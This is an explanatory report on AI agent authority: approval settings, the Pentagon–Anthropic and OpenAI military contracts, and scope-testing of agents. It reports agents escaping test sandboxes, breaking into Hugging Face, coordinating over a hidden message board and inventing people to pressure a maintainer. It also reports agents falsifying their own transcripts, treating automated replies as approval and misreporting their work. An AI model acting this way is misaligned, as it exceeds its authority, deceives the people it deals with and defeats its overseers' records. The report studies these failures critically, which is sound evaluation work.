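These examples fit the hypothesis but can't test it, because they helped to produce it. Bosch and colleagues present the hypothesis as a proposition for later work. The interviewees were mostly senior technical people at large organisations, with few from the legal or compliance departments that might have kept the actual permissions. The researchers used AI to help summarise the interviews but took their quotations from the transcripts. The study is good evidence that grants vary within organisations, but weaker evidence of what any particular agent had permission to do, because it rests on descriptions rather than the settings or policies themselves.

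### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's public API, which other businesses use to build its models into their own products. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but saw only separate tool calls through the API. A single call doesn't show whether a customer's software had asked someone for approval first.

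One measure was how long Claude Code worked before returning control to the user. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of these turns, the length that only one in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

Anthropic also measured how often users let the agent run without any manual approval. New users did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Anthropic limited this analysis to people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. The study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from others from the start, so the rise does not necessarily mean that ordinary users would come to trust the agent in the same way.

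Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports. Some had apparently moved from approving each step to watching and intervening, so fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less supervision.

Anthropic concluded that people give its models less freedom than the models could handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang", according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 per cent success rate. As Anthropic notes, that figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model runs. It is also a poor guide to how much freedom people should grant, since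 a shop, for example, would be unwise to let an agent run its checkout if the agent failed half the time.

### Why automatic approval is not a settled grant

An automatic approval rate measures how often people used the automatic approval setting, but not whether they were authorised to use it. If an online shop requires a person to approve changes to its live checkout, an engineer who turns off the prompts for that work breaks the policy. The same engineer may sensibly let the agent run freely on a disposable copy of the website. The rate counts both sessions, although her employer authorised only the second.

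The rate also depends on the product's defaults. During the study period, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless users changed the setting, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of AI agents on the market, accordingly described it as read-only by default. Anthropic acknowledged that part of the rise might reflect users adjusting the product to suit them. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began to make auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Manual approvals at a small company could have fallen sharply that week even if nobody there had decided to trust the agent more.

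Even manual approval can be a weak safeguard. Anthropic reports that users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a study that an outside firm ran for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and only 13.6 per cent rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

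Some agents are designed to use a user's past approvals to infer how much freedom the user wants to give them. *Hedwig* describes a coding system that works this way. In a test with a simulated user who approved 95 per cent of requests, the system began to check in less often and to skip its review of low-risk plans, though it still stopped for changes to security-sensitive files. This may save a careful user time. But if a user approved requests without reading them, the system would still take those approvals as a sign that the user wanted it to have more autonomy.

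### Broad and narrow grants

One argument for granting agents broad authority is that narrow grants make them much less useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that under Claude Code's earlier default, users could not start a large task and walk away, because the agent asked before every file change and shell command. An isolated environment, or sandbox, avoids the prompts, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that someone must configure it for each new capability. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because tired engineers had been drifting towards bypassing the checks altogether.

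Broader grants can also make the remaining approvals more meaningful. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code put to them, compared with 3 per cent of individual commands. People may reject a plan because they dislike its style, so the difference doesn't only reflect safety concerns, but it suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did.

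Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These figures favour a product Anthropic was promoting, and its own model did the grading. Users also chose their modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The testers weren't risking codebases of their own. Still, the results seriously challenge the idea that a prompt before every command amounts to careful human control. They support combining broad permission with an effective automated check, not simply turning the prompts off.

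Narrow grants let people predict what the agent will do and find out afterwards who allowed it. If the checkout agent had permission only to restart one server, people would know it couldn't delete orders. If it had a broad grant and did delete them, the engineer could say she only asked for a repair, the administrators could say they only kept the default, and the classifier that let the command through couldn't be held responsible.

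An agent given broad authority also has less to restrain it than an employee would, because it has no job to lose. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* observes that companies can give trusted staff wide access partly because professional duty and the fear of losing their jobs discourage misuse.

The shop can use different kinds of grant for different parts of the job. The agent could investigate freely in a copy of the checkout that contains no customer data, where its mistakes would do little harm. On the live system, it could have a one-hour credential to restart the server and undo the last update, and need the engineer's approval for anything else. She would then see two or three requests instead of fifty, each about something that matters. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, although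 they would rather not when a checkout breaks at two in the morning.

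## Military contracts and doctrine for general-purpose AI

Three layers of permission govern how armed forces use a general-purpose AI model. The developer's contract limits what they may use the model for, the defence department adds its own policies, and a commander decides what the model may do in a particular operation. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over which uses the developer's contract should prohibit.

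### Two exclusions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Anthropic's terms for the defence department were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services.

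The department and Anthropic both proposed open-ended permission with exclusions. The department wanted to exclude only unlawful uses, and Anthropic wanted to exclude two more. In the formula for the checkout agent, authority = D ∩ O ∩ R, the department wanted D, the developer's layer, to contain every lawful use. Only O and R, the department's own rules and orders, would then narrow Claude's authority. An "any lawful use" clause therefore prevents the supplier from objecting under the contract if a commander lawfully decides to let Claude fire a missile, but the clause doesn't itself authorise Claude to fire one.

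### The two sides' reasons

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for excluding fully autonomous weapons and surveillance in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to help the department improve their reliability. He objected to surveillance because the law has not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

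The argument about weapons depends on what models can do, so it could eventually stop applying as models improve. A precise exclusion would name the model version it covers and the tests a later version must pass. Better models would make the surveillance problem worse because they could combine more records. On surveillance, the department has a stronger argument that elected politicians, not a supplier, should decide what the government may do, although a supplier can also decline to sell its product for that use.

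Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, wrote in a memo of 2 March that its terms would restrict the department more than the law does. He also wrote that Anthropic had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says that Anthropic had reportedly asked how the department was using Claude, and that officials feared it might try to block some uses.

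In a court declaration, Michael traced the "approval role" to a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the company's red lines. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that Michael asked Amodei in early December whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and the company's models could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a similar account from a defence official, but with an intercontinental ballistic missile and a meeting in January.

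Anthropic disputes the implication. Its spokesperson said that every version of its proposed contract would have let its models support missile defence, according to NBC News' *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*. Both accounts can be true if the contract allowed Claude to help with missile defence but required an exception before it could launch interceptors by itself. Michael's objection would then be sound, because nobody can negotiate an exception while a missile is in flight. The parties could have solved this by agreeing the exception in advance, as a ship's captain decides beforehand when a gun may fire automatically.

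The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage restrictions. It also found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was in use. The restrictions limited what the department was allowed to do with Claude but could not physically prevent the department from breaking them.

Michael has since described wider restrictions, telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He may have been describing older terms, since Anthropic had agreed during the talks to remove most of its restrictions. Reports of a supplier's restrictions should therefore give the version and date of the terms.

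### "Lawful" and "fully autonomous"

A clause that permits any lawful use covers uses nobody foresaw when writing it. But somebody has to decide before the operation whether a use is lawful, and a court may never review that decision. AP summarised Hegseth's position as a demand that the company allow any use the Pentagon "deemed lawful".

The word "lawful" also gives engineers little guidance about what to connect to the model. An attack can be lawful against a warship at sea and unlawful in a crowded market, even if the same software selects the target. A use can also be lawful but beyond what the model can do reliably, which was Anthropic's main complaint about weapons. Michael seems to accept that permission should vary with the danger, since he said the military is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief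 Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Those procedures could supply the missing detail, but they would belong to the department's layer, so the department could change them without asking a supplier.

"Fully autonomous" is more specific, but its meaning can still be disputed. Amodei defined such weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, but a lawyer could argue that it falls outside Amodei's definition because an officer can stop the gun, so humans are not "entirely" out of the loop.

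The court's phrase for the same exclusion, "lethal autonomous warfare", is also ambiguous. A system that shoots down an uncrewed missile over the sea by itself might be fully autonomous without being lethal, since the interception may kill nobody. The parties could have avoided both problems by stating whether a person who can only stop an attack counts as being in the loop, and whether the exclusion covers weapons that fire only at objects.

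Michael rejected narrowing the exclusion by separating defensive from offensive weapons. In an email to Amodei, quoted by The Next Web (2026), he wrote that the Pentagon's world has "no distinction" between the two. He has a point about hardware, since a ship can use some missiles for either purpose. But his department's directive distinguishes between uses by exempting certain local defences from senior review. A contract could do the same by specifying what the weapon may fire at and under which conditions.

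### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains the main clauses. The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols. It may not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

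The contractual exclusion is narrower than the red line OpenAI announces on the same page, which bars anyone from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The exclusion applies only where some other rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which may not mean the same as human control, and it allows autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved or that qualify for an exemption. If the directive is the relevant policy, theclause might exclude very little.

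Policies can also change. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so its systems would have to meet current standards even if the government relaxed them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from the published wording, Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contracts that OpenAI appears to be wrong.

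The wording gives their reading some support. A sentence about testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the exclusion mentions only "Department policy", without a date. On that reading, the update to the directive that the White House ordered in June could shrink the exclusion without anyone amending the contract. OpenAI has published only the language it considers relevant, so another clause might settle the question. The parties could also settle it by adding a phrase such as "as in force on 27 February 2026".

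On 2 March, OpenAI and the department added a surveillance clause that addresses one of Amodei's examples. It prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data that the government has bought. Anthropic had warned the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The published wording covers only intentional surveillance, so it does not clearly prohibit this.

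Besides the contract, OpenAI relies on running the model in its own cloud, with classifiers (programs that check how people use it) and staff who hold security clearances. These measures may limit what the department can do with the model, whereas Anthropic's restrictions limited only what the department was permitted to do. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on "edge devices", such as a drone's own computer, which the agreement doesn't provide. This argument is good for a drone that has lost its radio link but weaker for a missile battery at a base, because a model in a distant data centre could send the battery commands over a cable.

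### The litigation

In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which led to two court cases. On 27 August, the California court ruled one designation unlawful. The law behind that designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, and the court found no such risk. It held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, although the department remained free to choose another supplier.

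On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation 2–1. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the court held that the department could treat a supplier's attempt to restrict the use of its models as a supply chain risk, even if the supplier had no hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

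The appeals court also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The court read the law as requiring only that Hegseth's determination be reasonable, and concluded that it was. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the department feared that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. But the agency in the California record, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the commercial version of Claude, not the version for national security work. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that Anthropic's two exclusions would have disrupted an operation, or that Claude is reliable enough to control weapons.

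On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department may exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts under the second law, and the California injunction still blocks the first designation.

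### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets but did not publish the new text. Bloomberg reviewed it for an article that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a future move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

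These passages describe what the armed forces might do later. They do not authorise any particular unit to let a particular system open fire, and Bloomberg's account mentions no target, commander or conditions for such an authorisation. "Initiates actions" could mean anything from pointing a camera at a suspicious truck to launching a missile at it. According to Bloomberg, the doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but doesn't provide them. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for complying with the law of war whatever tools they use.

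A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". The official was describing practice in June 2026, so the statement can be true even if practice later changes as the doctrine predicts. It also doesn't show what the department has authorised, since officials may have approved a system that nobody has used yet.

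Phalanx selects and fires at targets in automatic mode, so the official's statement accurately describes present use only if the official did not count the gun as an AI technology or was talking about something narrower, such as the software that helps staff plan strikes. "Critical" is also undefined. On the same day, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting that would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". That phrase could describe a person who approves each target or one who sets the criteria and watches the system.

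### A hypothetical approval for missile defence

Suppose the commander of an air defence brigade wants a general-purpose model to help protect one base from ballistic missiles. Her order reads: "Until 31 March, version 3 of the model may combine the base's radar tracks, identify ballistic missiles in flight, predict where they will land and recommend an interceptor to the fire control officer. Only the officer may fire. Everything else is forbidden." The supplier's terms and the department's policies allow these uses.

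| Action | May the model do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the officer that an object is probably a ballistic missile | Yes | The order lists identification |
| Recommend one interceptor over another | Yes | The order lists recommendations |
| Fire an interceptor | No | Only the officer may fire |
| Fire if the officer has not replied within 20 seconds | No | The order does not treat silence as approval |
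| Recommend shooting down an aircraft | No | The order covers only ballistic missiles |
| Recommend bombing the enemy's launcher | No | The order covers only missiles in flight |
| Use the radar to follow cars near the base | No | The order covers neither the object nor the purpose |
| Hand the task to another AI agent | No | The order does not allow delegation |
| Do the same work at a second base, or after 31 March | No | The order names one base and an end date |
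| Continue after an upgrade to version 4 | No | The order covers only version 3 |

If the commander had written only that the model was "approved for missile defence", the model's operators could have argued that this covered almost everything in the table, including bombing a launcher, since that prevents missile attacks. A supplier that agreed to "support missile defence" might likewise find that it had consented to air strikes.

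Suppose the commander expects several missiles at once and wants the model to fire by itself while the officer watches and can stop it. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the supplier would have no contractual objection if the plan was lawful. Whether Anthropic's exclusion applied would depend on whether an officer who can only stop the firing keeps humans in the loop. OpenAI's clause would probably not prohibit the plan if the system qualified for the directive's exemption for supervised local defence, because no department policy would then clearly require a person to approve each shot. However, OpenAI's announced red line would prohibit the plan, and the company might refuse to support it.

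None of these contracts would authorise the model to fire. The commander would still have to replace her order, and the department would have to test the combined system and review whether it was legal. The new order would need to state how many interceptors the model may launch, which tracks count as ballistic missiles, and what happens if the officer's link to the battery fails.

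## Testing whether AI agents stay within their authority

Suppose the online shop wants to know whether its coding agent would stay within its authority during a checkout repair. The administrators first write down the agent's scope. The agent may read logs, restart the checkout server and undo the server's last update, and it must ask the engineer before doing anything else. They then build a copy of the shop with invented customers, break the copy's checkout and give the agent an administrator login, which allows far more than the scope does. They run the repair 100 times, record every command and compare each one with the scope.

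They need to write the scope first because people easily excuse a shortcut that worked. If the agent gets orders flowing again by switching off the fraud check, relieved administrators may decide they would have approved it. The agent needs the extra access because an agent that can't reach the fraud check will leave it alone, however it would otherwise behave. The test would then mainly measure the shop's access controls and reveal very little about the agent.

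Some runs should have no authorised solution. For example, if the fraud check is causing the fault, none of the three permitted actions will help, and the agent should report this and ask how to proceed. In other runs a permitted action should work, because otherwise an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score.

### Counting violations

Suppose that in 100 runs, the agent stays within its scope in 95, takes one unauthorised action in each of four, and takes 46 in the last. Only 5 per cent of runs contain a violation, but there are 50 violations in total. Reporting "50 violations in 100 runs" would suggest that the agent misbehaves in half its runs. The total also depends on how the administrators separate actions, since they could count deleting 46 orders as 46 violations or as one. They should still publish the total, because the 5 per cent figure doesn't show how badly one run went.

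They also have to distinguish between an agent that breached a clear instruction and one that received an ambiguous instruction. Suppose the agent received only the request to "get checkout working again", without the written scope. If it switches off the fraud check, it exceeds its authority, because nobody permitted that, but it doesn't disobey an instruction. If the request included the full scope, the same action breaches a clear instruction. The shop may lose money in both cases. It can try to fix the first problem by rewriting the request, but better wording probably won't be enough to fix the second.

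### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had to make these distinctions after a test in July 2026. The test was meant to measure how well agents built on seven models could break into simulated computer networks, not whether they would stay within their scope. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the 122 runs.

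| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

AISI gives the number of runs only for the two named models. The nine runs for Mythos 5 and the 44 for the other models follow by subtraction.

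In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Most of the 19 actions were part of this one effort, so the total is a poor measure of how often agents left their scope.

The differences between models are also less certain than they appear in the table, because the runs could affect each other. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol agent used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. That run might have gone differently without the other agent.

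AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks. The prompt listed those networks and named several systems as out of scope, but it did not specify how the agents were allowed to use the internet, which AISI had left open so that they could download tools. Attacking one of the out-of-scope systems would clearly have breached the prompt. It is less clear whether opening an account with an outside company breached it. AISI also had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. The omission makes some of the smaller actions harder to classify, but permission to attack a list of simulated networks can't reasonably include manipulating a stranger.

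Some prompts also contained errors that made the task look impossible to complete within its scope. AISI thinks these errors contributed to the behaviour but don't fully explain it, because agents given the correct instructions acted the same way in some runs.

A mistake by testers can cause a violation even when the agent appears to be following its instructions. In another case that OpenAI describes, the testing company Irregular told models that they had no internet access and asked them to break into a fictional target. The target's name matched a real website's address, and a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. One model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the simulation. Nobody had authorised an attack on that site, but it would be inaccurate to record this as the model disobeying an instruction.

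AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to find out the most the models could do. Its rate of 8.2 per cent therefore applies to agents that were instructed to hack, given a very hard task and an open internet connection, and run without those filters. None of these conditions apply when a customer asks the public version of a model to tidy a spreadsheet. AISI writes that it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings and has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. The results are more relevant to AI companies' own laboratories, where researchers also run models with reduced safeguards.

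Nobody was monitoring the runs live for out-of-scope actions. The activity began on 25 July. General security monitoring detected it on 28 July, and AISI stopped it within about an hour. AISI has since promised live monitoring, tighter control of internet access and checks that each task can be solved within its scope.

### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

In September, AISI published a new evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. This time the software projects and maintainers that the agents attacked were simulated. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI had again switched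 off the cyber classifiers.

The article doesn't give the number of runs for any model. A rate of 29.2 per cent could be 7 runs out of 24 or 70 out of 240, and the second would be much stronger evidence.

Some of the 29.2 per cent may reflect unclear instructions. AISI later rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only "occasionally", according to Help Net Security. Those later runs are the best evidence that Astra breached clear instructions, so the exact rate of such attacks in them would be more useful than the 29.2 per cent figure. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian report on the test, adds that Astra sometimes justified an attack by saying that nothing prohibited it, which treats a list of permitted targets as if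 it also allowed targets not on it.

Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This reply was a poor choice for a scope test, because a contractor who asked a client for permission and got the same answer might well think the client had agreed. A plain "no" would have shown whether Astra respects a refusal, and no reply would have shown whether it waits for an answer.

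The two models ranked the other way round in OpenAI's own test, which the company built after the Hugging Face incident in July to see whether models exceed their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none, according to OpenAI's launch announcement. OpenAI also reported that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the launch announcement for omitting less favourable independent findings, although OpenAI described them in Astra's system card (its safety documentation).

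Both sets of results can be correct, because the tests measured different things. AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, not failed attempts, so Sol's lower rate in the scope test may partly reflect a lack of skill. Astra is a much better hacker than Sol. In a later AISI test of hacking ability, Astra broke through a simulated company network in all 11 runs it finished, while Sol never did (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Skill is probably not the whole explanation, since AISI also found that Astra conducted a range of unsanctioned activities more often, including creating fake identities.

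OpenAI's result of zero has a different weakness. A developer that has just investigated a failure knows what to correct, and a test based on that failure may not reveal other failures. AISI acknowledges a similar limit in its own work, which also drew on past incidents, and calls detecting new kinds of failure an open problem.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. A model that detects signs of a simulation may behave better because the signs suggest it is being judged, or worse because they suggest no real person will get hurt. The measured rate could therefore be higher or lower than the same model's rate on a live system, even with the same instructions and the same safeguards switched off.

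### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, when they left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents' authority, their capability in that environment and their actions were very different from one another.

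| Subject | Authorised | Made possible by the environment | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | The test software assigned to each agent | Any outside service the agents could reach once online | Break-ins at Hugging Face and in OpenAI's own research systems |
| Internet | No access, apart from software packages supplied through an internal store | The store had its own internet connection and undiscovered security flaws | Agents used the store to get onto the public internet |
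| Other agents | Each agent was to work alone | All of them shared the store, so one could leave notes for another | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files |

OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers for the test, and the agents ran without the system prompts and automatic reviews that its public products use. The company claims that its production guardrails would have recognised the activity as unsafe.

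The instructions were much clearer here than in AISI's July test, and at least some agents recognised the limit in their reasoning. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Another noted that its task was to exploit the assigned target, not Hugging Face, and paused. A third agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. That message couldn't authorise the attack, because the agent that posted it had never been given permission itself.

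OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate, and their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 700 agents joined the attack. It illustrates how agents reasoned their way into it despite recognising that it was out of scope. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so probably only a few per cent took part. That was still enough for a serious break-in because the agents pooled their discoveries. As in AISI's test, the runs weren't independent, and most of the 700 might never have attacked Hugging Face without the message board.

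Impossible tasks were a large part of the problem. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR explains that some had no valid solution, which the makers of ExploitGym had not intended. Many agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they got it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how agents got their answers.

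The incident also shows why testers should keep their records out of the agents' reach. The agents researched how to falsify the transcripts of their own actions, and METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages. Anyone who judged those runs from the transcripts alone could have missed a violation.

METR's investigation was more independent than OpenAI's own, but it had limits. Three researchers spent six days at the company and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR states that the report notes any important removals. The researchers covered only 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's account of what happened before and after.

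Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. After another alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. The company shut down the package store on 5 July after agents had taken control of it, and restarted the hacking tests two days later. It detected suspicious activity again on 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face break-in had ended.

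### A release that depended on scope

On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for release on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users.

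Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in tests, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had or hadn't done. It was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task gets difficult. OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The shop would have the same difficulty with its checkout agent, because an agent that keeps trying after the permitted repairs have failed is more likely both to fix the checkout and to switch off the fraud check.

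These reports do not give the number of test runs, the violation rate, the written scope or the threshold the model missed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its scope in one run in ten or one in ten thousand, or whether another company would have released it. They also can't tell how much the tests alone influenced the decision. OpenAI had recently paused much of its work on its most capable models after another agent got around internet restrictions, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* notes that the company also faced a lawsuit from Florida's attorney general and a Senate hearing that week.

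OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further. It has since released a successor, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents mainly as a better and cheaper model for professional work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the new model's system card, which compares it with GPT-6 Astra, not with the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether it acts as people intend, but showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, so one of the two problems Jain gave for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra remained.

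## What observed use shows about authority

Testers know an agent's scope because they wrote it. Outside a test, observers usually learn what a system did and try to infer what it was permitted to do. They may assume that a system is authorised to do whatever it can do, or that one reported use shows standing permission. They may also mistake one operating mode for the whole system, treat official silence as proof that nobody has used a weapon, or treat existing practice as general acceptance. Any of these conclusions could be true, but each needs evidence that outsiders rarely have.

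### The evidence each inference needs

The Switchblade 600, an American drone that circles before diving onto a target, shows why capability is a poor guide to authority. According to Just Security, earlier versions could keep pursuing a chosen target after losing their radio link, but operators still did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive. An analyst couldn't tell from the specification alone when operators handed over control, or whether their commander would allow them to do it earlier. That would require the order or procedure setting out which functions the crew may use.

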